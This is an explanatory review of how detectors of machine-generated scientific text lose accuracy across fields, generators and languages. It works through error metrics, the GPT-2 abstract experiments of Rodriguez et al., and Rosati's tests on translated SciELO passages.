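# How detectors of machine-generated scientific text lose accuracy in new fields and languages

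## What a detector learns and what changes between fields

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that scores how likely a text is to have been written by a language model rather than a person. Publishers, conference organisers and universities began using detectors after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers train or tune a detector on one collection of texts, but users often run it on texts from scientific fields or in languages that the collection hardly covered. The detector may be less accurate on these texts than on the developers' own.

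NeurIPS, a leading artificial intelligence conference, screened submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track required authors to write the text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. In a blog post, the track's chairs reported running about 970 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram splits a paper into windows, by default of 250 to 350 words, and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. Windows above 0.75 count as AI-generated, and the paper's score is the percentage of such windows. At the default setting, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. The chairs then switched to windows of about 100 words, which made high scores harder to reach, and rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. They rejected 77 of these on a score of 90% or more alone, and the rest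 on a lower score combined with other evidence, such as a declaration that the authors had used no AI. Another 123 papers faced rejection unless their authors documented their own work.

As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. All were written before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more. But the chairs chose these papers because they resemble position papers in style and content, so the result doesn't show how Pangram would score papers in a field such as chemistry.

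Other screens cover many more fields. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, note that PNAS Nexus, a multidisciplinary journal, lists Pangram among its tools. They took the version of Pangram that NeurIPS had used and tested it on abstracts from PNAS, the sister journal of PNAS Nexus. It flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It missed 45.2% of the abstracts rewritten by language models in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences, though the health figure rests on only 40 papers, with 23 rewrites of each.

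### Two ways to build a detector

A supervised detector is a classifier trained on texts labeled human or machine. Nakajima and Mizuno built theirs in a fairly standard way. They collected abstracts that PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT, and had a language model (the generator) rewrite each one. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters, on 3,164 human abstracts and as many rewrites. At each step of fine-tuning, the training procedure compares the model's guess with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Finally, they found the score that only 1% of another 5,000 human abstracts exceeded, and flagged any text that scored above it. When the same generator produced the rewrites for both training and testing, the median detector caught 99.9% of the test rewrites.

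A classifier learns whatever separates the human texts from the machine texts in its training data, and some of that may have nothing to do with who wrote them. Nakajima and Mizuno's human abstracts came from a database that uses straight quotation marks and plain-character subscripts, while the machine rewrites still had the generators' curly quotation marks and markup. A classifier trained on these texts could have scored very well by learning typography, so Nakajima and Mizuno first converted everything to the plain form, which changed 46.2% of the rewrites.

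A detector may also use subject matter as a shortcut. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company guarded against this in an early version of its classifier. A language model wrote counterparts to human documents in the training set, matching their content closely so that topic would be of little use in telling the two apart. After a first round of training, the company ran the classifier on about 28 million human documents, added those it wrongly flagged and new machine-written counterparts to the training set, and trained it again. This directly corrects false alarms only in the fields and kinds of writing that the pool of human documents contains.

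A zero-shot detector needs no labelled texts except to set its threshold. It runs the text through an existing language model and measures how predictable the text is. The model reads one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The detector takes the probability of the token that actually follows and averages the negative logarithms over all L tokens:

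log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Generators tend to choose likely tokens, so machine text usually has a lower perplexity than human text, and the simplest zero-shot detectors flag any text whose perplexity is below a set value. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) lists other scores in this family. Some use each token's rank among the model's predictions, and others compare the token with alternatives the model samples in its place (Fast-DetectGPT).

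Raw perplexity depends on the topic as well as the author. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote, on request, about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The combination is improbable to a model that doesn't have the request, and the paragraph's perplexity was well above the average for human writing. The paper's detector, Binoculars, therefore divides the log-perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a closely related model on the same text. An odd topic raises both numbers, so much of its effect cancels. Binoculars flags texts that score below 0.901, and it correctly flagged the capybara paragraph, which scored 0.73.

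### Thresholds and error rates

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a text is classed as machine-written. In the model card for one of its version 3 releases, Pangram labels scores up to 0.25 as human and scores from 0.75 as AI, with two grades of AI assistance in between. Moving a threshold so that fewer human texts are wrongly flagged also tends to make the detector miss more machine texts. The table gives invented results for a test of 100 human and 100 machine texts, comparing one detector at two thresholds with two procedures that ignore the text.

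| Procedure | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, high threshold | 60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.984 | 0.745 |
| Detector, low threshold | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

Recall is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In a balanced test, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. A detector that scores about 0.667 on such a test may therefore have stopped telling the texts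 apart. That score is not far below the 0.745 of the high threshold, even though the high threshold wrongly accuses only one author for every hundred wrongly accused by flagging everything.

Precision also depends on the share of texts that are machine-written. If 100 of a journal's 1,000 manuscripts are machine-written, the low threshold flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 human ones. Precision drops from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the detector is the same.

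AUROC doesn't need a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one machine text and one human text, in which the machine text has the higher score. There are 10,000 possible pairs here, so if the machine text scores higher in 9,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the scores separate the two groups well but in the wrong order.

AUROC is a weak measure for screening because it doesn't reflect the threshold a screen has to use. If every score is 0.2 higher in a new field, for human and machine texts alike, AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold wrongly flags many more human texts. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC is often a poor guide to how much machine text a detector catches when the false positive rate must stay below 1%, and they report recall at a false positive rate of 0.01% instead.

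A false positive rate applies only to the kind of human text it was measured on. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 0.0041% for the current generation of Pangram, or about one human text in 24,000. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open Pangram model on web pages, with thresholds set to give a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts. The model flagged 4.5% of the English-only control pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Those counts somewhat overstate the true rate, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

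### What can change between training and use

Domain shift is a difference between the texts used to train a detector and the texts it later classifies. The field can change, as when a detector trained on physics papers (the source field) is used on biomedical ones (the target field). The genre can also change, from abstracts to peer reviews or e-mails, with or without a change of subject. Emi and Spero tested a change of genre by leaving all e-mail out of the training set. Their detector then wrongly flagged 0.8% of e-mails from the energy company Enron as machine-written and missed about 2% of machine-written counterparts. After they added most of the Enron e-mails to the training set, the detector made no errors on the 1,000 they had held out.

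A machine-translated text may carry traces of the translation program even when it is in a language the detector handles well. The right verdict on such a text depends partly on how "machine-generated" is defined. The NeurIPS chairs classed machine translation as borderline under their rules, and *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the model card of Pangram 4.1 places AI translations outside the detector's scope.

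The machine texts can also change while the human texts stay the same. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector on GPT-4's rewrites and never updated it. It detected at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward, although the journal, language and type of text were the same. Even a single generator produces different text under different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how readily it picks unlikely words, or a penalty on repetition. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that a mild repetition penalty left Fast-DetectGPT unable to separate human from machine texts. With Binoculars, the same penalty moved the scores of machine texts across the threshold, so the detector classified them as human.

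Several of these changes often occur together. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detects over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, on news, creative writing and student essays. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran it on their PNAS abstracts, it missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites for every generator, even at a false positive rate of 1%. The two tests differed in genre and generators, and also in task, since a rewrite keeps the content of a human original. It is therefore impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the loss is due to the scientific subject matter.

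### How far scientific fields differ as text

Research unrelated to detectors shows that scientific fields differ in the words they use and what those words mean. In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) used 12 million English abstracts from 293 subfields to score how closely each word is associated with a subfield. Scores range from −1 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, with 0 meaning that the word and subfield are independent. "Treg", an abbreviation for regulatory T cells, scored 0.346 in immunology, and "antidumping" scored 0.396 in international trade. Everyday words also change meaning between fields. For example, "root" refers to part of a tooth in dentistry and part of a plant in horticulture.

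Differences of this kind change how predictable a text is, which is what a zero-shot detector measures. Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *M2D2*, computed the perplexity (here without the logarithm) of academic papers under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It averaged 22.7 for statistics, 26.1 for mathematics, 31.6 for astrophysics and 35.1 for art. If a detector used a single cut-off on raw perplexity, human-written statistics papers would therefore be closer, on average, to being flagged as machine-generated than human-written art papers.

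Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on papers from one field at a time and tested it on the others. Training on philosophy lowered the perplexity of art papers to 30.4, but training on mathematics raised it to 66.1, almost double the level without extra training. The mathematics result is an example of negative transfer, in which training on one field makes a model worse on another. Vocabulary overlap strongly predicted how well the training carried over.

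Reid and colleagues' experiments also allow a rough comparison of genre and field. On mathematics papers, a model with extra training on Wikipedia's mathematics articles reached a perplexity of 19.6, while models with extra training on papers from other fields averaged 15.1 (lower is better). Sharing the genre therefore helped more than sharing the subject, and the same was true for physics and computer science. On art papers, however, training on Wikipedia articles about culture and the arts worked much better, at 35.3 against 47.1, and philosophy papers showed the same pattern. An art paper seems to resemble an encyclopedia article on art more than it resembles a physics paper. These humanities results do not fit Reid and colleagues' conclusion that the source of a text is a stronger indicator than its topic.

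Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *CiteWorth*, come closer to a supervised detector's situation than work on perplexity does, because they study a classifier that decides whether a sentence needs a citation. They took sentences from chemistry, engineering, computer science, psychology and biology and averaged the language model BERT's outputs for each one. This gave each sentence an embedding, a list of numbers that works as a position in space. They then grouped the sentences by position, without using the field labels. The groups' purity, the share of sentences whose own field was the most common in their group, was 57.61%. With five fields of equal size, groups unrelated to field would have a purity of roughly 20%. Engineering lay close to computer science, and biology close to chemistry.

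Next they trained a classifier on each field and tested it on all five. In every test field, the classifier trained on that field did best. On computer science, the classifier trained on computer science reached an F1 of 61.99 out of 100, compared with 60.11 for the one trained on engineering and 56.69 for the one trained on psychology. F1 tended to be lower when the embeddings of the training and test fields were farther apart. The correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 in absolute value, although each is based on only five training fields.

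In the same results, the classifier trained on chemistry scored higher on biology (68.23) than on chemistry (67.58). Biology is an easier field for this task, and a classifier trained on biology scored higher still there, at 69.12. Measuring the loss from a change of field therefore requires comparing two classifiers on the same target texts, one trained in the target field and one trained elsewhere. Comparing one classifier's scores across fields mixes that loss with differences in the fields' difficulty.

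## From physics to biomedicine: the GPT-2 abstracts of Rodriguez et al. (2022)

In *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022) trained some detectors on physics abstracts, some on biomedical abstracts and some on a mixture, then tested them all on the same, mostly biomedical, abstracts. The machine-generated texts came from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Later papers have cited the results as evidence both that detectors fail in a new field and that a few labelled examples are enough to adapt them.

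### The adversary and the defender

The experiment simulates an adversary who produces fake abstracts and a defender who tries to catch them. The adversary fine-tunes GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on abstracts from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, which is mostly biomedical with some computer science, then uses it to generate new abstracts of the same kind.

The defender has no access to the adversary's model and relies on two other sources of training text. One is a proxy generator, a second copy of GPT-2 Medium that the defender tunes on abstracts from CORE, a collection of open-access papers. Proxy text takes very little effort to label because the defender knows which abstracts came from CORE and which from the model. The other source is target labels, which are abstracts from the adversary's field that a subject expert has marked as human or machine. These take a lot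 of work because someone has to find and check each one. Rodriguez and colleagues assumed that the expert never makes a mistake.

Rodriguez et al. tuned three proxy generators, one on 237,620 biomedical abstracts, one on the same number of physics abstracts and one on both sets together. They trained each detector in two stages, first fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 100,000 proxy abstracts, half human-written and half machine-written, and then fine-tuning the result on 100 to 10,000 labeled target abstracts. A defender without labeled target abstracts can use the detector from the first stage.

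Every detector classified the same 2,000 test abstracts, 1,000 human-written ones from Semantic Scholar and 1,000 from the adversary's generator. Accuracy is the share of abstracts a detector classified correctly, so random guessing would score about .50.

### Proxy text and target labels

The task was fairly easy with plenty of labelled text from the target collection. In a preliminary comparison of classifiers trained on 10,000 such abstracts, RoBERTa-large reached an accuracy of .95, the smaller RoBERTa-base .93, and a classifier that only counts words .64. GPT-2 had apparently learned the field's vocabulary well enough that word counts did little to distinguish its abstracts from human ones.

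Without target labels, accuracy was far lower, even for detectors trained on biomedical text. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy after training on different amounts of biomedical proxy text and target labels.

| Proxy abstracts | No target labels | 100 target labels | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .68 | .69 | .80 | .92 |
| 100 | .59 | .67 | .68 | .90 | .95 |
| 500 | .58 | .89 | .82 | .84 | .94 |
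| 1,000 | .54 | .89 | .75 | .89 | .94 |
| 10,000 | .67 | .81 | .88 | .90 | .95 |
| 100,000 | .65 | .82 | .84 | .84 | .92 |

The best detector without target labels reached .67, and one trained on 100 target labels without proxy text reached .68. Training on 500 proxy abstracts and then 100 target labels raised this to .89, well above the .80 reached with 1,000 target labels alone. Easily obtained text from roughly the right field can therefore replace a good deal of expert labelling, though the proxy text hardly mattered with 10,000 target labels.

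A detector can have fairly high accuracy and still wrongly flag many human authors. After training on 10,000 proxy abstracts and 100 labeled target abstracts, the detector had an accuracy of .81 and a recall of .95. It therefore classified about 1,620 of the 2,000 test abstracts correctly, including 950 of the 1,000 machine-written ones. The other 670 or so were human-written, so it wrongly flagged about 330 of the 1,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of roughly 33%.

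The figures also don't show whether the target labels taught the detector new signs of machine writing or mainly corrected its threshold. AUROC would help distinguish the two because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but Rodriguez and colleagues report only accuracy, precision and recall.

### Negative transfer from physics

The effect of the field is clearest when target labels are scarce. The next table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large when the second stage used 100 target labels and the proxy text came from biomedicine, both fields or physics. Without proxy text, accuracy was .68.

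| Proxy abstracts | Biomedicine | Both fields | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | .67 | .87 | .78 |
| 500 | .89 | .82 | .83 |
| 1,000 | .89 | .85 | .84 |
| 10,000 | .81 | .69 | .62 |
| 100,000 | .82 | .70 | .66 |

Training on 10,000 physics abstracts and then on the 100 target labels gave an accuracy of .62, compared with .68 from the target labels alone. This negative transfer amounts to about 120 more mistakes on the 2,000 test abstracts. However, using only 1,000 physics abstracts raised accuracy from .68 to .84.

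Part of the reason may be the length of the first stage. Rodriguez and colleagues trained RoBERTa for 80 passes over a set of 100 proxy abstracts, 16 passes over a set of 500 and 8 passes over every larger set. Counting repeats, RoBERTa processed 8,000 proxy examples for each of the three smallest sets, 80,000 for the set of 10,000 and 800,000 for the largest. The second stage, with its 100 labels, always came to 8,000 examples. The two stages were therefore equally long up to 1,000 proxy abstracts, but at 10,000 the first was ten times as long. By then the detector may have come to rely on features of the proxy text, and the second stage may have been too short to undo that reliance.

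Long training on proxy text did not lower accuracy when that text closely resembled the target. In a separate experiment on paragraphs, Rodriguez and colleagues took the proxy and target texts from one collection of biomedical papers. With 100 target labels, going from 1,000 to 10,000 proxy paragraphs raised accuracy from .89 to .94. On abstracts, the same increase lowered accuracy by .08 with biomedical proxy text, .16 with the mixture and .22 with physics. Accuracy seems to fall only when long training is combined with a mismatch, and it fell further the less the proxy text resembled the target.

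How much weight can the drop from .68 to .62 bear? With 2,000 test abstracts, the luck of which ones ended up in the test accounts for a margin of about .02 either way. The luck of the training run probably matters more. With 1,000 biomedical proxy abstracts, going from 100 to 500 target labels lowered accuracy from .89 to .75, and it is hard to see why correct labels from the right field would do that. RoBERTa-large trained only on 10,000 abstracts from the target collection scored .95 in the preliminary comparison and .92 in the main results, in what looks like the same set-up. Rodriguez and colleagues give a single figure for each combination and report no repeated runs. I would therefore not

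 rest the case for negative transfer on that one pair of numbers. The drop between 1,000 and 10,000 proxy abstracts is firmer evidence, because it appears in all three columns and is largest for physics.

### Further pretraining on STEM text

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried continuing RoBERTa-large's original training before either stage, using about 916,000 abstracts from CORE in physics, biomedicine, computer science, mathematics and other STEM fields. This training, in which the model learns to fill in hidden words, requires no labels or machine-written text. It adapts the model to scientific prose but does not train it to detect machine-written text.

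The resulting detector reached .91 accuracy with 100 target labels when the proxy text was biomedical. When the proxy text came from physics or from both fields, the detector needed 500 target labels to reach the same accuracy, so the defender had to obtain about 400 more labels from experts.

With biomedical proxy text, the extra pretraining usually added between one and five points of accuracy. It helped more when the proxy text was less like the target, and most when a large amount of proxy text came before a small number of target labels, the setting where negative transfer had appeared. But the pretraining collection included the biomedical part of CORE, so the model had already processed a lot of unlabelled text from the target field. A defender in a field with few open-access papers might gain less.

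### Field, source and temperature

Like the physics detector, the detectors trained on biomedical proxy text did badly without target labels, reaching .67 at best. The target collection's subject matter differed from biomedicine only in its share of computer science, so the change of field explains little of their poor performance, and two other things had also changed.

The proxy text came from CORE and the target text from Semantic Scholar, and databases differ in the journals they cover and in how they store abstracts. The tuned models reproduced some of these formatting details. One generated physics abstract ends with a comment giving the number of pages and figures, and a biomedical one ends with a notice that the abstract was truncated at 250 words.

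The other was the temperature. Rodriguez and colleagues ran the adversary's generator at 1.0 and the proxy generators at 0.8, because a real defender would not know the adversary's setting. A generator at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one token is 50 times as likely as another at temperature 1.0, it is about 133 times as likely at 0.8. The proxy generators therefore produced unusual words less often than the adversary's, and a detector trained on their output might misclassify the adversary's more varied text as human.

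*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* tested both factors separately, with text from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. A RoBERTa detector trained on text from temperatures below 1 had an accuracy of .95 on similar text and .79 on text from temperature 1. A detector trained on a mixture of sampling settings had an average accuracy of .96, which fell to .72 when the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from a different source. Either effect could account for a good part of the fall from .95 to .67, although the texts in these tests were mostly not scientific.

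The paragraph experiment suggests that the source mattered more than the temperature. Its two generators learned from different papers in a single collection, and a detector trained on 10,000 proxy paragraphs reached .93 without any target labels. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the two temperatures as part of their general design, so the generators presumably differed in temperature here too, with little effect on accuracy. But paragraphs differ from abstracts in other ways, and these generators, unlike those for abstracts, wrote each paragraph as a continuation of the one before it. When the proxy generator wrote without the preceding paragraph as a prompt, accuracy fell from .93 to .83, mostly because the detector missed more machine text, even though the field, the source and the generator's size stayed the same.

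Comparing the biomedical and physics columns in the table for 100 target labels gives the fairest estimate of the effect of field alone, because in both the proxy text came from CORE and from a generator of the same size at the same temperature. Physics was .11 better than biomedicine with 100 proxy abstracts, which is probably noise, but .05 to .06 worse with 500 or 1,000 and .16 to .19 worse with the two largest sets. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the field made little difference once the defender had 1,000 or more target labels.

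### Whether a few hundred labels are enough

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "only a few hundred labels are sufficient for good performance", even when a physics detector has to work on biomedicine. Mobin and Islam (2025), in *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3*, also cite the experiment as showing that detectors transfer with few labelled examples. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, a large benchmark for detectors, instead list it among studies showing that detectors are not robust to unseen domains. Rosati (2022), in *SynSciPass*, also reads it as showing that detectors generalize poorly from physics to biomedicine, but grants that a few samples from the new field help.

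The pessimistic reading fits a detector before it has been trained on any labels from the target field, and the optimistic reading fits it after its second stage of training. But as a claim about fields, the pessimistic reading leaves out the poor results of the detectors trained on biomedical text.

The optimistic reading depends on whether an accuracy of .91 is good enough. It means about 180 mistakes on the 2,000 test abstracts. If these fall equally on human and machine texts, the detector wrongly flags 9% of human-written abstracts, nine times the rate that Nakajima and Mizuno allowed for their detector. That might be acceptable for deciding which abstracts an expert should read first, but hardly for rejecting papers.

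Building a labelled set may also require an expert to read many more abstracts than the set contains. Half of the labelled abstracts in the experiment were machine-written. If 10% of the abstracts in circulation are machine-written, an expert has to read about 500 to find the 50 needed for a balanced set of 100, and about 2,500 for a balanced set of 500.

The expert must also be able to recognise machine text, which was fairly easy with GPT-2. The errors Rodriguez and colleagues found in 75 of its biomedical abstracts include invented words such as "halliopeusing", an artery whose abbreviation doesn't match its name, and a study of six groups of 75 children whose first group has 66. Current generators make such mistakes far less often, so accurate labels are probably harder to get now.

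A defender with 100 labels also has to decide how much proxy text to use. With physics text, 1,000 abstracts gave .84 and 10,000 gave .62, but the defender can only discover this by setting aside some of the labels for testing, which leaves fewer for training.

### Tampered papers

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether detectors could find machine-written paragraphs inside full papers. They took biomedical papers and replaced some paragraphs with GPT-2's text. The detector, which had an accuracy of .94 on single paragraphs, gave each paragraph i a probability sᵢ of being machine-written. One way to combine these is to compute the probability that at least one paragraph is machine-written:

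P = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

On 500 human and 500 tampered papers, this rule had a recall of .99 to 1 but a precision of .55 to .56. It flagged almost every tampered paper, but also about 400 of the 500 human ones.

Small error rates add up over a whole paper. If a detector wrongly flags 6% of human paragraphs and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of the 25 paragraphs in a human-written paper is 0.94²⁵, or about 21%. It would therefore flag about 79% of such papers at least once. Real errors overlap, so they add up more slowly. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, at least one of them flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, compared with the roughly 21% expected if the errors had been independent.

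False positives were most common in short paragraphs, so Rodriguez and colleagues tried ignoring these. The hardest papers to detect had a single machine-written paragraph. When the researchers skipped paragraphs of up to 500 characters, they caught 78% of these papers and wrongly flagged about 27% of human-written papers. When they skipped paragraphs of up to 1,000 characters, they wrongly flagged about 4% but caught only 37%, because they had skipped the machine-written paragraph in 64% of the tampered papers.

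Another approach was to rank papers by the share of their paragraphs that the detector flagged, much as Pangram reports a percentage of windows. When about half of the paragraphs in each tampered paper were machine-written, 95% of the 500 highest-ranked papers were tampered. When only one paragraph was machine-written, 59% were, compared with the 50% expected from a random ranking.

### Newer generators

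GPT-2 is now of mainly historical interest, and Rodriguez and colleagues left open whether their method would work on GPT-3 and its successors. Detectors built for GPT-2's text do poorly on text from later models. Dugan and colleagues tested one based on RoBERTa-large at a false positive rate of 5%, and it caught 96.3% of GPT-2's texts but only 33.8% of GPT-4's. On Nakajima and Mizuno's set of PNAS abstracts, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by each of 23 newer models.

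Training on more recent models helps until a generator changes sharply. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on rewrites by all of a vendor's earlier models and tested them on its next one. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 models, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family. The human abstracts all came from the same journal, so a change of field did not cause these drops.

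Nakajima and Mizuno did not test two-stage training with a few hundred target labels, but one of their results is relevant. They trained a single detector on 3,164 rewrites drawn at random from all 23 models, about 138 from each, and it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. When they used all the available rewrites from every model, the detector missed 37.9%. A detector trained only on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them. As with the physics abstracts, a large amount of other training text seems to have made the relevant examples less effective.

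## Translated papers: a detector at chance on Spanish-to-English text

Many researchers write in their first language and publish in English, sometimes with the help of a translation program. Most of the English words then come from the program, although a person did the research and made the argument. In 2022, Rosati tested a detector on such text and found that it did no better than guessing.

### The test on SciELO passages

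The detector was DeBERTa v3, a pretrained language model similar to RoBERTa. Rosati fine-tuned it on DAGPap22, the data from a 2022 competition to detect machine-generated scientific text. It reached an F1 of 99.6 out of 100 on the competition's own passages.

Rosati then took 1,000 passages from SciELO, an online collection of mainly Latin American journals, that existed in both English and Spanish. Rosati labelled the published English versions as human, ran the Spanish versions through Google Translate, and labelled the output as machine-generated. Both halves had the same content, so a detector could not use topic to tell them apart.

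F1 fell to 52.0, with precision of 49.6 and recall of 54.6. The detector flagged 546 of the 1,000 machine translations and about 555 of the 1,000 published English passages. Rosati attributes the low F1 mostly to poor recall, but higher recall alone would not have made the detector useful, because it also flagged more than half of the passages labelled human.

Rosati repeated the test with other training data, including SynSciPass, a dataset built to make detectors more robust. The last column of the table is calculated from precision and recall, and the last row shows a procedure that ignores the text.

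| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Published English passages flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGPap22 | 49.6 | 54.6 | 52.0 | about 555 |
| DAGPap22, after further pretraining on scientific text | 50.4 | 65.7 | 57.0 | about 645 |
| SynSciPass | 50.2 | 94.5 | 65.6 | about 935 |
| SynSciPass, translations only | 50.0 | 99.1 | 66.5 | about 990 |
| SynSciPass, minus two translation programs | 50.1 | 99.1 | 66.5 | about 985 |
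| SynSciPass and DAGPap22 | 50.4 | 93.9 | 65.6 | about 925 |
| None: flag everything | 50.0 | 100 | 66.7 | 1,000 |

Training on SynSciPass raised F1 from 52.0 to 65.6 only because the detector went from guessing to flagging nearly every passage. Precision stayed within half a point of 50 throughout, and no detector beat the F1 of 66.7 that comes from flagging everything. Rosati presents the rise as a gain in robustness, but warns that the detectors are still not safe for publishers to use.

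The scores may still have contained some information that the threshold discarded. Rosati also ranked each detector's decisions by confidence and averaged the error rate while adding less and less confident decisions. Guessing gives about 50 on this measure, and lower is better. The detector trained only on translations scored 41.3, so its most confident flags were right somewhat more often than chance. A higher threshold might have made it slightly useful, but choosing one would have required labelled passages from SciELO.

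### Separate labels for generation, paraphrase and translation

Rosati designed SynSciPass so that a detector could report what kind of tool had produced a passage. A journal editor might accept a translation but want to look harder at a passage that a language model had written from scratch. The dataset has about 100,000 human passages of two to ten sentences, taken from papers on arXiv and PubMed, and about 10,500 machine passages with three labels:

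- **Generation:** language models such as GPT-2 and BLOOM continued from the first sentence of a human passage. SCIgen, a program that assembles nonsense computer science papers, supplied the rest.
- **Paraphrase:** rewording tools such as Spinbot rewrote human passages.
- **Translation:** programs translated human passages into another language and back into English.

On held-out passages from the same dataset, DeBERTa chose the right label 99.6% of the time. Labeling everything human would have been right about 90% of the time, so the F1 scores for each label are more informative. They were 97.4 for generation, 96.9 for paraphrase and 96.2 for translation.

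One likely reason the detector recognised translations so well here but failed on SciELO is that its training translations were unusual. Rosati discarded any machine passage that was more than 10% similar to its source, which removed the translations that stayed close to the original wording. Google's English in the SciELO test was much closer to the published English, with a BLEU score of 40.9. BLEU measures the overlap in short runs of words, and a score of 100 means identical text.

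Passage length may also have affected the result. The SciELO corpus pairs its texts sentence by sentence, and its English sentences average about 29 tokens, compared with 142 for the passages in SynSciPass. Rosati gives no length for the SciELO passages. If they were single sentences, the detector had about a fifth as much text to classify per passage.

Rosati also tested each dataset's detector on the other dataset. The detector trained on DAGPap22 had an F1 of 31.4 on SynSciPass, and the one trained on SynSciPass had an F1 of 81.3 on DAGPap22. These scores are not comparable with each other or with those on SciELO, because F1 depends on the share of machine-made text in the test set. About 10% of SynSciPass is machine-made, so 31.4 is better than the F1 of about 17 that flagging every passage would give. Rosati does not give the share for DAGPap22. If it were two-thirds, flagging every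 passage would give an F1 of 80, and 81.3 would be a poor result.

Rosati also removed one generator's passages at a time from the training data and tested the detector on that generator. Leaving out a version of GPT-2 tuned on arXiv papers did not change F1 on its passages, which was 97.9. The training data still contained passages from two other GPT-2 models, neither tuned on scientific papers. Leaving out BLOOM, the only model of its family, cut F1 on BLOOM's passages from 96.3 to 28.0. Each generator had only about 100 test passages, but a fall of 68 points is far too large to be noise. For this detector, training on passages from the generator's family mattered much more than whether the models behind those passages had been tuned on scientific papers.

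### How SciELO's English was written

The SciELO test assumes that people wrote the published English. The passages came from a corpus that Soares, Moreira and Becker (2019) describe in *A Large Parallel Corpus of Full-Text Scientific Articles*. They call the different language versions of an article translations, and while checking the corpus by hand, they found errors that show the direction of some translations. One Spanish passage mentions students doing their "internado" (internship) at a medical school, but the published English calls them "boarding school students".

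At least some of the "human" English is therefore translated from Spanish, and the corpus doesn't record who or what translated it. Journals' rules differ. Sinéctica's *English translation of articles published in Spanish*, for example, requires authors who want an English version to pay for it and prove that a qualified professional translated it. That professional could still start with a machine translation and correct it.

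Most of the published passages are unlikely to be raw Google output. Google's translations had a BLEU score of 40.9 against the published English, only a little higher than the 37.9 for a system that Soares and colleagues trained themselves. If journals had pasted in Google's text, the overlap would probably have been much greater, although Google Translate has changed over the years.

For some passages, then, the test compared two translations of the same Spanish text, which makes the results harder to interpret. The detector trained on SynSciPass's translations flagged 99% of the published English. It may have been responding to real traces of translation, or it may have flagged anything that didn't read like arXiv and PubMed papers. Running it on SciELO articles originally written in English would help show which.

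### What a translation should count as

In most detection datasets, "machine-generated" means that a model supplied at least some of the content. The Google passages have the same label, although a person supplied all of their content and the machine only translated it into English. A publisher that allows translation tools would want a detector to flag neither half of the SciELO test, but such a detector would have had a recall of zero.

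However, a publisher could not have used the DAGPap22 detector under either definition, though the definition affects how to describe its failure. If machine translations count as human writing, all of its roughly 1,100 flags (55% of the 2,000 passages) were false positives.

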